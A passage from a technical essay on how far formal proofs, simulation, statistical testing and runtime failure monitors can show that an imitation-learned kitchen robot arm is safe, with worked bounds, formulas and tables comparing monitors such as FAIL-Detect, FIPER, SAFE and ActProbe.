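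The final guarantee is statistical. Huang and colleagues took 200 simulated starting scenes, gave each a random camera shift and recorded the largest change in the commanded action over 16 stored moments. They used the second-largest of the 200 results as the bound. For a new scene and shift drawn in the same way, the largest change will stay within this bound with at least 99% probability. Across three training runs, the median bound fell from 0.191 to 0.111, in the policy's own action units.

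This is a useful measure of how sensitive the policy is to its camera, but it is far from a proof of safety. The bound limits only how much the action can change, and an unchanged action can still be dangerous. The 16 moments come from runs with the camera in its proper place, so the bound leaves out errors that build up as the robot acts on shifted images. The method also often failed to produce capable policies, with only three of ten tasks reaching 85% success both with and without camera shifts.

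The set calculation alone would have given much weaker results. For the specially trained policies, the calculated set was typically 16 times as wide as the largest change a deliberate search could find. For policies trained in other ways, it was more than 500 times as wide.

Robotics papers also use "verification" for methods that may well make robots more reliable but don't prove anything about a set of inputs. *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) trains a component to pick the most promising of several action chunks sampled from a frozen π0.5. *Do What You Say* (2025) uses GPT-4o, a vision-language model, as its verifier to assess from images of simulated outcomes whether the robot achieved its subtask.

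### Where proofs about imitation work

Proofs become practical when the dynamics are known and the state is small. One set of problems in the 2026 competition covers nine control tasks with two to six state variables. The designers built the equations of motion into the networks, so a verifier could check that the whole loop takes every safe state in a certain region to a next state in the same region. Three tools solved all 12 problems. The quadrotor problems in the table are similar, except that a small network trained to approximate the quadrotor supplies the dynamics. A proof about that loop applies to a real quadrotor only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

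Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, go further and allow part of the dynamics to be unknown. They write the motion of the system as

$$dX_t=\big(f(t,X_t)+g(t)\,u_t+\Lambda_\mu(t,X_t)\big)\,dt+\Lambda_\sigma(t,X_t)\,dW_t$$

Here $X_t$ is the state and $u_t$ is the control command. The functions $f$ and $g$ are the known part of the model, $\Lambda_\mu$ is the error in that model, and the last term is random disturbance. The work is divided between two layers.

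The upper layer is an imitation-learned policy. It is trained to match both the expert's actions and how those actions change when the state changes slightly, so it learns to correct small deviations. The lower layer is an adaptive controller that needs no training. It predicts the state from the known model, compares the prediction with the measured state and attributes the difference to the unknown terms. It then adds a smoothed command that cancels as much of the difference as the motors can.

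Each layer has its own bound, and the two add up:

$$\max_t\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert X_t-x_t^{*}\rVert\ \le\ \rho_{\text{policy}}+\rho_{\text{model}}$$

The left side is the largest expected distance between the robot's state and the expert's at any moment. The first term on the right shrinks roughly as $\log n / n$ with the number of demonstrations $n$, so going from 200 to 2,000 would cut it about sevenfold. The second term doesn't depend on the demonstrations, so collecting more of them can't make up for a poor model.

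Gahlawat and colleagues tested this on a simulated system with four state variables and 20 demonstrations. The policy alone stayed close to the expert when the model was accurate, but became unstable once they added the unknown terms. The lower layer brought the system back under control in 100 simulated runs.

The assumptions are far too strong for the cup-clearing task. The designers must know $f$, $g$ and upper limits on the unknown terms. Under the expert's control, nearby paths must converge at a known rate, but the paths of a cup tipped past its balance point don't. The policies must be smooth, with known limits on how fast their outputs change. The controller must also measure the state directly, whereas the cup-clearing arm gets images. In the experiment, the expert was a formula, so its response to small changes could be calculated exactly. An ordinary recording of a person doesn't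 show how they would respond to small changes.

The arm's own joints come much closer to meeting these conditions. Suppose a proof shows that the gripper always stays within 1 centimetre of its commanded position. If something other than the network keeps every commanded position at least 3 centimetres from a fixed glass shelf, the gripper stays at least 2 centimetres from it, whatever the network does. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) similarly uses reachability to check a diffusion policy's actions while the robot runs.

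### Can a simulator replace the missing model?

Even if nobody can write equations for the kitchen, a computer may be able to imitate it. A physics simulator calculates motion from equations and from settings such as mass and friction. A scene reconstruction turns photographs or scans of a real room into a three-dimensional model, so that simulated cameras show something close to the real view. A video world model is a network trained on recordings to predict the images that follow a given action.

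Interest in the last kind is growing quickly. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, used Google's video generator Veo to evaluate robot policies. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, cites two more projects that build world models for evaluation, WorldEval and GigaWorld-1.

All three substitutes produce individual runs, so even a million simulated runs establish nothing about the cases between them. They also rely on guesses to fill the gaps in the table above. In a physics simulator, someone chose the friction of the wet handle. A reconstruction can reproduce the look of a cup without revealing its weight. A world model learns from recordings, and if none of them include spilt tea, it may show the cup staying upright when a real one would fall.

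Developers often use simulated tests to decide which policy is better, and a simulator can rank policies correctly while getting every success rate wrong. Suppose three policies succeed in 60%, 75% and 90% of runs on the real arm, but in 30%, 45% and 60% of runs in simulation. The simulated rates give the right ranking and correlate perfectly with the real ones, yet each is 30 points too low. That error doesn't matter to a developer choosing between the policies, but it does matter to a certifier, who needs the rate itself. If the simulated rates were too high instead, they would make a dangerous robot look acceptable.

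A correction worked out on these three policies might not fit a fourth. If the new policy grips cups by the rim, its failures depend on parts of the simulator that the earlier comparison never tested. The correction might also not hold under new conditions. In the tests described earlier, new lighting and backgrounds hardly affected π0.5 in simulation, but on a real robot it failed in at least half the runs under such changes. The tasks differed, so this does not test the simulator directly, but it is a good reason not to assume that a simulated success rate will hold in a real kitchen.

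Rare hazards make the problem worse. Suppose the real arm injures someone once in 10,000 runs, and the simulator gets the outcome wrong in one run in 1,000. In 10,000 runs it will report about 11 injuries, about ten of them false. Its injury rate will be about 11 times the real one, even though it gets 99.9% of outcomes right. A simulator that can't represent the hazard at all, for instance because its cups contain no liquid, will report no injuries from it however many runs it does.

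Scoring by task success hides harm in simulation too. *Do What You Say* gives GPT-4o only the start and end of each simulated action sequence, so this check would miss anything the gripper hit on the way.

Simulation is more useful for finding problems than for showing that injuries are rare. If the simulated arm hits a person's hand when they lean forward, the team can repeat the situation on the real arm with a padded dummy. If the real arm hits the dummy too, the problem is real, however inaccurate the simulator is. Showing that the injury rate is low is much harder, because someone has to measure how often the simulator correctly predicts whether the real arm would injure someone. Statistical methods can combine simulated and real trials, but they still need trials on the real arm.

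## How much safety can testing show?

Testing the real arm with real tea and a real person doesn't require equations to model either one. But most runs of a fairly dangerous arm also end without harm, so a short test can't distinguish it from a safe one.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose each run has the same probability $p$ of a hazardous failure, and no run affects another. The chance that $n$ runs in a row are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. After a clean record, the usual 95% bound rules out every value of $p$ for which that chance was below 5%. The largest value left is

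$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 50 clean runs the bound is 5.8%, so an arm that hurts someone in about one run in 17 could still have completed all 50 without hurting anyone.

Showing that a robot arm has fewer than one hazardous failure in 1,000 runs takes 2,995 runs without one, or about 50 hours at a minute each. In a home that uses the arm ten times a day, one failure in 1,000 runs would mean one every 100 days. Showing fewer than one in a million takes about 3 million clean runs, or 50,000 hours. A hundred arms working around the clock could finish in three weeks, but people would have to reset a hundred tables every minute. The team would also need to replace volunteers with padded dummies and program them to make movements such as reaching for a cup.

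After a single failure, a test needs many more runs to show the same level of safety. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the Clopper-Pearson bound, a standard exact bound, for records that include failures. With $k$ failures in $n$ runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k$.

| Hazardous failures seen | Bound after 50 runs | Runs needed to show less than 1 in 1,000 |
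|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% | 2,995 |
| 1 | 9.1% | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 12.1% | about 6,290 |

The team has to choose a row before testing starts. Vincent and colleagues warn against running a policy until enough results look favourable. Suppose a team plans 2,995 runs but extends the test to 4,740 if it sees one failure. A policy with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 can then pass with either no failures in 2,995 runs or one in 4,740, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

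Policies that are safe enough can also fail the test. An arm with a true failure rate of one in 2,000, half the permitted rate, gets through 2,995 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. At one in 10,000, it passes 74% of the time. A maker who wants to be fairly sure of passing therefore needs a policy that fails about a tenth as often as the claim allows.

The 95% is how often the method gives a correct bound, not the probability that this particular arm is safe. Calculating that probability requires a starting belief. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely before testing, then after $n$ clean runs, the chance that the next $m$ are all clean is $(n+1)/(n+m+1)$. After 2,995 clean runs, that chance is about one half for another 2,995 runs and about 0.1% for 3 million. An engineer who knows that the motors are too weak to hurt anyone would start with a more favourable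 belief, but most of the confidence would then come from that knowledge rather than from the tests.

### Why testing alone cannot reach very low rates

Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) cites requirements for a failure probability below $10^{-9}$ per hour in some safety-critical systems. By the bound above, showing that a system meets such a requirement would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

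In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods can't feasibly quantify reliability at such levels. They also considered two ways to avoid the long tests. The first is to extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, but they found this still requires excessive testing. The second is to run several separately written programs and assume that they fail independently.

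Applying the second idea to robots, by letting the arm move only when two policies agree that it is safe, doesn't reduce the testing needed. If each policy makes a dangerous move in one run in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail in only one run in a million. But two policies trained on the same 200 demonstrations may fail together, for example when a cat appears, because neither has seen one. A team would need the same 3 million runs to confirm that joint failures are that rare.

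*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that developers of the most critical software usually don't rigorously demonstrate that it meets its numerical target. Such software might be reliable enough without anyone being able to show it. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the levels of reliability that engineers can justify scientifically "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that it is very difficult to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

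A cup-clearing arm doesn't need a failure rate as low as $10^{-9}$ per hour, but its makers have less evidence beyond testing because they can't back up the tests with a code review.

Testing can still support a low injury rate if the team splits the claim in two. Suppose tests show that the arm strikes someone in fewer than one run in 1,000, and separate measurements show that fewer than one strike in 1,000 causes an injury. Together, these results put the injury rate below one in a million runs. The injury measurements have to cover the strikes this policy makes, including any to the face.

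### How many trials robot policies get

Researchers usually test robot policies far less than any of this requires. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) say in *Beyond Binary Success* that practical limits often restrict evaluations to between 10 and 60 trials. Even if no trial had a hazardous failure, the upper bound on the hazardous failure rate would be 26% after 10 trials and 4.9% after 60.

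Abuelsamen surveyed 113 methods for robot hands and found that 89 of the papers tested on a real robot, and that 19 of those never gave the number of trials. Among papers that gave a number for each task or condition, the most common was ten. He calculates that measuring a success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 runs.

Vincent and colleagues developed a method for calculating a lower bound on a cloned policy's true success rate from a small number of tests. The bound is slightly tighter than Clopper and Pearson's. In their ice-pouring tests, described earlier, 38 successes in 50 runs in one setting gave a lower bound of 64.1% with 95% confidence, and 4 successes in 50 in another gave 3.5%. A user who needs a 60% success rate could accept the policy in the first setting and reject it in the second.

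The team checked the method on five simulated tasks, calculating 100 bounds per task, each from 40 runs. The bounds held between 90% and 97% of the time, close to the intended 95%. The method requires no knowledge of the network or the physics, but each bound applies only to the conditions tested.

For graded scores, it helps to bound the whole distribution as well as the average, because a good average can hide a few terrible runs. The standard bound has a margin of $\sqrt{\ln 20/(2n)}$ for $n$ runs, which is 17 percentage points for 50 runs. A tighter version exists, but it is not tight enough to reveal an injury that happens once in 1,000 runs.

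### Comparing two policies

Developers mostly test policies to find out which is better. A sequential test makes this cheaper by letting them stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Snyder and colleagues keep a running score $X$, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials, they update it:

$$X_{\text{next}}=X\,\bigl(1+\xi\,(r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}})\bigr)$$

Here $r_{\text{new}}$ and $r_{\text{old}}$ are the two policies' results, between 0 and 1, and $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses before seeing those results. With $\xi=0.5$, a pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies $X$ by 1.5, and a pair in which only the old one succeeds halves it. If the two policies are equally good, these changes cancel on average, and the chance that $X$ ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The developer can therefore check after every pair, stop when $X$ reaches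 20 and declare the new policy better, which would take eight wins if there were no losses.

Snyder and colleagues applied this test to existing data from a study of two policies on five real and five simulated tasks. They compared it with an earlier sequential test called STEP, which accepts only success or failure. Their test also accepts partial credit, and each task had six to eight possible scores.

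| | Fixed number of trials | STEP, success or failure | New test, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five real tasks | 500 | 376 | 286 |
| Five simulated tasks | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |

On the real robot, STEP reached a decision on two of the five tasks, and the new test with partial credit reached one on four. The new test saves trials, but it assumes that they are independent and that conditions stay the same throughout.

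These savings don't carry over to certification. A new policy can be better than the old one without either being safe, and partial credit for finished steps doesn't measure the risk of injury. A sequential test can still reject a dangerous arm early, but it needs as many clean runs as a fixed-length test to accept a safe one. Suppose a certifier keeps a similar running score against the claim that the arm fails at least once in 1,000 runs. The 5% error limit allows each clean run to multiply the score by at most 1/0.999, or about 1.001. Reaching a score of 20 then takes 2,995 clean runs, the same number as before.

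A team could grade safety too, for example by recording how close the gripper came to the person in each run. Fifty runs in which the gripper stayed at least 20 centimetres away are more reassuring than fifty in which it came within 1 centimetre. But to estimate an injury rate from those distances, the team has to assume how often the gripper would come much closer, and the fifty runs contain no examples of that.

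### Adding simulated trials

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine a few real trials with many simulated ones. Their method, SureSim, runs $n$ trials both on the real robot and in a matching simulation, plus $N$ more in simulation only. If $Y_i$ is a real score and $f_i$ the matching simulated score, the estimate of real performance is

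$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N}f_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)$$

The first term is the average simulated score, and the second corrects it by the average difference in the paired trials. If the simulator gives 80% overall but real scores average ten points lower in the paired trials, the estimate is 70%. The correction fully removes the error of a simulator that is always ten points too high, but the estimate becomes less precise as the difference varies more from one trial to the next.

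They tested the method on two policies that moved toy kitchen objects, with 60 paired trials in each test. For a diffusion policy trained on 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. Adding 700 simulated trials narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.160. They estimated that achieving this with real trials alone would have taken over 25% more of them. For π0, the other policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the estimated reduction in real trials was just over 20%.

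When they left out the hardest of π0's four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulated trials no longer helped. The simulator apparently predicted which positions were hard, but not which objects the policy would drop in the easy ones. This is discouraging for safety tests, because when a policy almost never hurts anyone, there is very little variation for a simulator to predict.

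The guarantee assumes that the real and simulated trials are random draws from the same range of conditions. Badithela and colleagues could only approximate this, because most of their simulated objects came from a separate online collection. The paired trials also set a limit that extra simulation can't remove. If nobody gets hurt in either the real or simulated runs of 60 paired trials, the real arm could still cause harm that the simulator misses in up to 4.9% of runs.

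### Why the arithmetic is optimistic

The 3/n bound assumes that each test run is an independent sample of the conditions in use, which is hard to arrange. As with the five kitchens earlier, we learn little about the next home from 2,995 runs at one table. Conditions also change over time. The gripper pads are only 50 hours old when the 50-hour test ends, but a customer may use the same pads for three years.

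The injury rate measured in a test also depends on the conditions the tester chooses. Suppose a robot arm hurts someone in 2% of the runs in which a person reaches across its path, and never otherwise. If people reach across in 1% of test runs, the arm will hurt someone in an average of one run in 5,000. If they do so in 5% of runs at home, the same policy will hurt someone in one run in 1,000. Volunteers tend to reach across less often when they know the robot is experimental.

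Success rates don't show how safe a policy is, because they don't measure harm. GS and colleagues instead count a run as failed if it misses its goal or exceeds its safety limit. They tested this criterion on policies trained by reinforcement learning in simulation.

A combined count of unfinished tasks and injuries can help reject a bad policy, but it can't show that injuries are rare. If the cup-clearing arm leaves a cup behind in 10% of runs and hurts someone in 0.1%, its combined failure rate is about 10%. That rate would hardly change if the injuries doubled, so a certifier needs a separate count of hazardous failures.

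That count should also include only runs in which the arm moved. In Cowling's tests of SmolVLA, the arm never started moving in 47% of rollouts. If the cup-clearing arm stayed still in half of its 2,995 clean runs, only about 1,500 of them tested its movement. The upper bound on the injury rate is then one in 500 moving runs. An update that fixed the starting problem could greatly improve the success rate but double the injury rate per run, because the arm would move in twice as many runs.

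### Searching for failures on purpose

Engineers can look for the conditions that cause a rare failure instead of waiting for it to happen. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) does this in simulation for a robot that picks up objects and puts them down. The first stage spread 10,000 runs evenly over eight factors, such as the object's weight, its friction and the number of obstacles. The second stage added 10,000 runs in the regions where the first had found success rates between 30% and 70%, since small changes matter most there.

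The search gave a rule for when the robot starts to fail. For an object of mass $m$ in kilograms, the friction coefficient at which success and failure are equally likely is

$$\mu^*(m)=\frac{1.469+0.419m}{3.691-1.400m}$$

For a 0.4-kilogram cup, this is about 0.52. An engineer could use such a rule to decide which cups to try first on the real arm. But the fitted model separates successes from failures only moderately well, and Kim's controller followed a written script. A policy that works from camera images may fail because of things like the colour of a nearby object, which isn't among the eight factors.

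The search doesn't show how often the robot will fail in use. The same controller had a success rate of 33.3% in the first stage and 63.9% in the second because Kim chose different conditions, and neither set describes a particular factory.

DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* explains how importance sampling can estimate a failure rate from a search focused on failures. Engineers use a statistical model to find the conditions where failures are likely, and test those more often. They then weight each result by how common its conditions are in normal use, relative to how common they were in the test.

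For example, suppose people reach across the arm's path in 1% of ordinary runs, and the team makes a dummy do so in half of 1,000 test runs. Each reaching run gets a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. If the arm strikes the dummy in ten of those runs and in no others, the estimated rate is 10 × 0.02 / 1,000, or one in 5,000. In 1,000 ordinary runs, the team would probably have seen no strikes.

The upper bound on the failure rate improves much less than the estimate. The other 500 runs had no failures, but they can't rule out a failure rate of up to 0.6% in the situations that make up 99% of normal use. DNV recommends keeping some of the tests for normal conditions, in case the search for failures missed the situations where they occur. Proving a very low failure rate still takes many ordinary runs, unless the team has another reason to believe that ordinary situations are harmless.

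The weights also have to be right. If people actually reach across in 5% of runs, the estimate is five times too low. DNV reports tighter bounds than ordinary testing gave in two case studies, one of a car's cruise control and one of a quadrotor. The conditions in both are easier to describe in numbers than those in a kitchen with people in it.

### What records from robots in use could add

Robots already in homes could supply far more runs than any laboratory. A fleet of 1,000 arms, each used ten times a day, completes 3 million runs in 300 days. These runs also take place in real kitchens, with cats and people who reach for their cups. If nobody gets hurt, the simple bound on the injury rate is one in a million runs.

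But gathering this evidence exposes customers to the risk. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the fleet would cause about one hazardous failure a day, and 300 by the end of the test.

The runs also have to come from one policy. If the company installs a retrained network every month, each version gets only 300,000 runs, and its bound is one in 100,000. Even with a frozen policy, a year without reports supports a bound of only one in 100,000 if customers report just one minor burn in ten. A company that announces a million runs without injury would therefore need to say which versions ran, what it counted as an injury and how it checked for injuries.

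Interventions are more common than injuries, so they give more data. The company could log each time an owner presses the stop button or a remote operator takes over. But it is hard to know what would have happened without the intervention. Gao and colleagues note that fewer interventions may reduce costs, but withholding necessary help can undermine safety. A falling intervention rate could mean that the arm has improved, or that its operators have become less careful. The team can check some cases by recreating the scene with a dummy and letting the arm continue.

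A company can limit the risk by enlarging the fleet in stages, but a clean record justifies little growth at each stage. After $n$ clean runs, the upper bound on the hazardous failure rate is about $3/n$, so another $n$ runs could still include up to three hazardous failures on average, whether $n$ is 3,000 or 3 million. To keep that average down to 0.03, each stage could add only 1% to the runs completed so far, and doubling the total would take about 70 stages.

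## Can a monitor tell when the policy is about to fail?

An arm that fails too often to pass such tests might still be acceptable if something stopped it before each failure did harm. A runtime monitor watches the policy in operation and raises an alarm when failure seems likely. It doesn't have to work out the right action, so it can be far simpler than the policy. One monitor described below has about 24,000 parameters, compared with π0's 3.3 billion.

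### What monitors measure

Most monitors compute a failure score at each moment of a run and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Some scores measure how unusual the current observation is. Random network distillation does this by training one network, on observations from successful runs, to reproduce the outputs of another network whose random weights never change. The score is the size of the difference between the two networks' outputs, which usually differ on unfamiliar observations. A cat on the table would probably raise the score, but so might a new tablecloth that the policy handles well.

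A monitor can also sample several actions from the policy for the same observation and measure how much they differ. The distance between samples can be misleading, because if half go left around a wine glass and half go right, they are far apart, but either route would be fine. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the space of gripper positions into cells and calculates the entropy, $-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c$, where $p_c$ is the share of samples in cell $c$. An even split between two cells gives 1 bit, however far apart the cells are. Samples scattered evenly over eight cells give 3 bits, which suggests that the policy has no clear plan.

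A monitor can also compare successive action chunks. Suppose each chunk contains 30 commands and the arm executes 15 before the policy outputs the next chunk. The 15 unused commands cover the same moments as the first 15 of the new chunk, and large differences between them mean that the planned motion keeps changing. An earlier monitor called STAC compares batches of sampled chunks, often 256 at a time. But the batches also differ sharply when a policy settles on going left or right, so STAC can falsely signal a failure when the policy is making an ordinary choice.

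A vision-language model can also monitor the camera images and judge whether the task is progressing. For example, it might detect a cup lying on its side. But Römer and colleagues point out that such monitors are slow and react only after an error is visible.

### FAIL-Detect, step by step

Failures are no safer to record for a monitor than for a policy, and they come in too many kinds to list. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, built a monitor called FAIL-Detect from successful runs alone. They compared several scores, and the most consistent was one they call logpZO. It uses flow matching, as many policies do, but to turn observations into noise instead of noise into actions. For an observation $o$, written as a list of numbers from the image encoder and the joints, a trained network $f$ gives

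$$z=o+f(o),\qquad s=\lVert z\rVert^2$$

For a familiar observation, $z$ looks like a draw of standard Gaussian noise, so the score $s$ should be close to the number of entries in $z$, which was 274 in three of the simulated tasks. An unfamiliar observation tends to give a larger $s$.

Scores also change in the normal course of a run, for instance when the gripper closes, so FAIL-Detect uses a threshold that varies with time. Xu and colleagues divide the successful calibration runs into two groups. They average the scores of one group at each time step to get $\mu_t$. For each run in the other group, they find the largest deviation from that average at any time step, scaled by a factor $c_t$ that can allow for how much scores normally vary at that point. A high quantile of these deviations gives the width $h$, and the monitor raises an alarm when

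$$s_t>\mu_t+h\,c_t$$

They set the quantile so that at most 5% of successful runs should cause an alarm.

The tests included four simulated tasks: putting a square nut on a rod, passing a hammer between two arms, moving a can, and assembling a frame. A real two-armed robot also had to fold a towel twice and, in a separate task, set a fallen cup upright and wipe up the spill. Some tests created unfamiliar conditions by raising the simulated camera 10 centimetres during the run, crumpling the towel beside a spatula, or giving the robot a green towel to wipe with.

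The best scores averaged a balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that cause an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't, so random guessing would average 50%. A developer would have to choose a score before seeing such results, and might not choose the best one.

On average, the fastest alarms came before a successful run would have ended. STAC was much slower. On the square-nut task, its alarm came at step 352 on average, although successful runs took about 151 steps. When Xu and colleagues gave STAC a time-varying threshold, the average fell to step 119. With this threshold, alarms came earlier in all eight simulated settings, but accuracy (weighted by how common successes and failures were) got worse in three of them.

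STAC also took 1.45 seconds to calculate each score, compared with about 0.04 seconds for logpZO. The cup-clearing arm gets a new command every 0.1 seconds, so it would carry out 14 commands while STAC calculated one score.

### What the threshold guarantees

Conformal prediction is the method behind these thresholds. It is easiest to follow with one score per run, such as the highest score the run reached. Suppose the team has 50 successful calibration runs and wants false alarms on at most 10% of successful runs. It sorts the 50 scores and uses the one with rank

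$$\lceil (50+1)\times 0.9\rceil=\lceil 45.9\rceil=46$$

The threshold is therefore the 46th smallest score. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined order. It triggers an alarm only if it takes one of the last five, so the probability of a false alarm is 5/51 ≈ 9.8%. This holds for any score, however complicated the network that calculates it, provided the team fixed the scoring method before looking at the calibration runs.

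The 9.8% is an average over all the sets of 50 runs the team might have collected. With the particular set it has, the true rate will lie between about 4% and 17% nine times out of ten. The number of runs also limits how low a target the team can choose. Guaranteeing 1% takes at least 99 successful runs. Xu and colleagues had only 13 runs to set the width of the band in one of their real settings, and ranking 13 scores can't guarantee a rate below 1/14, or about 7%.

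The guarantee does not limit the share of failures the monitor misses. A monitor that ignored the robot and used a random number as its score would also meet the 10% limit, and it would catch about 10% of failures. Römer and colleagues state that a guarantee about failures would require failure data. If a monitor caught every one of 29 independent, representative failures, the team could say with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of them. An arm that has one hazardous failure in 1,000 runs would need about 29,000 runs to produce 29 failures, so the team would have to stage them with a dummy and hope that they resemble real ones.

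Most alarms will also be false, because hazardous failures are rare. Over 1,000 successful runs, a monitor with a 10% false-alarm rate raises 100 false alarms, while it can catch at most about one hazardous failure in the same period. A home that uses the arm ten times a day would get about one false alarm a day, and the owner may soon switch the monitor off. Limiting false alarms to about one a month would require at least 299 successful calibration runs, and the monitor would probably miss more failures because its alarm threshold would be higher.

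### Combining signals

Römer and colleagues designed their monitor, FIPER, to ignore harmless novelty. It combines random network distillation with the entropy of sampled actions, adds up each score over a recent window, and raises an alarm only when both totals are too high. It needs no failed runs. The researchers used 50 successful runs for each of three simulated tasks and 10 for each of two real-world tasks, in which robots folded a rope into a pretzel shape and pushed a chair under a table.

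The table gives averages over the five tasks. The alarm time is a share of the time allowed for the run and covers only failures that the monitor caught.

| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs with an alarm | Average alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both scores are high | Looser, no guarantee | 91% | 35% | 30% |
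| Either score is high | Conformal band | 98% | 82% | 8% |

FIPER's headline results, an average accuracy of 78% and an alarm 30% of the way through a run, come from the looser threshold, which the guarantee doesn't cover. With the conformal band, the balanced accuracy is the same, but the monitor misses 28% of failures and takes longer to catch the others. Römer and colleagues suggest raising the alarm on either score when failures could endanger people, but with the conformal band that would interrupt four out of five successful runs.

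### Monitors for tasks they have not seen

FIPER and FAIL-Detect need calibration runs for each task, which is impractical for a vision-language-action policy that takes new instructions every day. *SAFE* (2025) describes a monitor for such policies, trained on successful and failed runs. Its input is the policy's internal features, the numbers in the last layer before the policy produces an action. In one simulated run, these features moved into a region typical of failing runs when the robot dropped a pot. Failures from different tasks fell in the same region, so a small network could learn to recognise it.

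The monitor's two versions reached 77% and 78% on tasks left out of its training, averaged over four simulated benchmarks, compared with 74% for the best alternative. These figures are the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Each run's score is the highest it received at any point, including after the robot had dropped the object.

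*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the first quarter of each run. Besides the time and a description of the task, its monitor uses only the commands the policy outputs. It measures how large these commands are and how far overlapping chunks of them disagree. The monitor learns from labelled failures, using up to 50 runs per task.

| Monitor | Main signals | Needs failed runs | Result on unseen tasks, first quarter of the run |
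|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect's logpZO score | Unusual observations | No | 53–67% |
| SAFE, simpler version | Policy's internal features | Yes | 59–71% |
| ActProbe | Chunk consistency and size of commands | Yes | 71–76% |

Huang and colleagues measured these scores, which are again areas under the ROC curve, on four combinations of policy and simulator. They applied logpZO to actions instead of observations, so its row isn't a direct test of FAIL-Detect as Xu and colleagues built it. They didn't run FIPER on all four combinations. On one, their reproduction of FIPER scored 71.0% on unseen tasks, and ActProbe scored 72.1%.

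Predicting a failure early is harder than recognising it afterwards. In a separate comparison on three of these combinations, ActProbe scored 88–99% on unseen tasks when judging the whole run, but 73–75% when judging from only the first quarter. Part of the difference may be that a run still going near its time limit has probably failed already.

ActProbe did much worse when Huang and colleagues trained it in simulation and then applied it to recordings of a real humanoid robot picking up a pear or a milk carton. It classified 6 of 12 runs correctly on one task and 5 of 12 on the other, while SAFE got 2 and 3. On any 12 runs, one of two simple rules, always raising the alarm or never raising it, must be right at least 6 times, so neither monitor beat the better rule. The test was hard because the robot body was different and the threshold was set entirely in simulation. But a team that hopes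 to avoid collecting failures on its own robot would be relying on this kind of transfer.

### When the calibration runs come from another kitchen

The ranking argument holds only if new successful runs statistically resemble the calibration runs. This condition fails if the team calibrates the monitor at its own table and the robot then works in a customer's kitchen. In tests on the real robot, Xu and colleagues found that a monitor using thresholds from familiar conditions often marked most runs under changed conditions as failures, including successful ones. Those successful runs were often slow or jerky, and the researchers suggest that some should perhaps count as failures.

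FIPER's results show a smaller mismatch. Römer and colleagues set the conformal band for false-alarm rates of 1% to 10%, but 16% of successful test runs triggered an alarm. Most of their test runs were under changed conditions. They also used the same successful runs both to train the observation score and to calibrate it, which the proof doesn't allow.

An installer could recalibrate the monitor with 50 successful runs in each new kitchen. At 20 seconds each, that takes about 17 minutes of robot motion, plus time to reset the table. But someone has to supervise those runs without a calibrated monitor. The threshold is also valid only for the policy and conditions in those runs, so the installer has to repeat the calibration after every retraining.

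False alarms are at least easy to notice. A shift can also lower the scores of failing runs, and the monitor then gives no warning.

### Confident errors

A policy can act consistently and still be wrong, like the one that reached for a bottle Zhou and colleagues had removed. Its samples might agree and its action chunks join smoothly even as the gripper moves towards somebody's forearm. FIPER would then raise no alarm, because it requires high entropy as well as an unusual observation. A monitor that relied on the observation alone might detect the forearm, but Xu and colleagues found that their learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images.

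For all four monitors, failure means not completing the task, so a run in which the arm brushes past someone's face can be labeled a success and go into the calibration set. That run may then raise the threshold, so that the monitor doesn't flag similar motions. The team could label runs by harm instead, but it would have very few harmful runs to learn from.

### Is there time to stop?

Suppose an arm is moving at 1 metre a second and the alarm comes half a second before it would hit a person's hand. The gripper is then 50 centimetres away. If the brakes respond within 0.1 seconds and slow the arm at 1 metre per second squared, as in the earlier examples, it needs 10 centimetres before braking starts and another 50 to stop. It hits the hand at

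$$\sqrt{1^2-2\times1\times0.4}\approx0.45\ \text{m/s}$$

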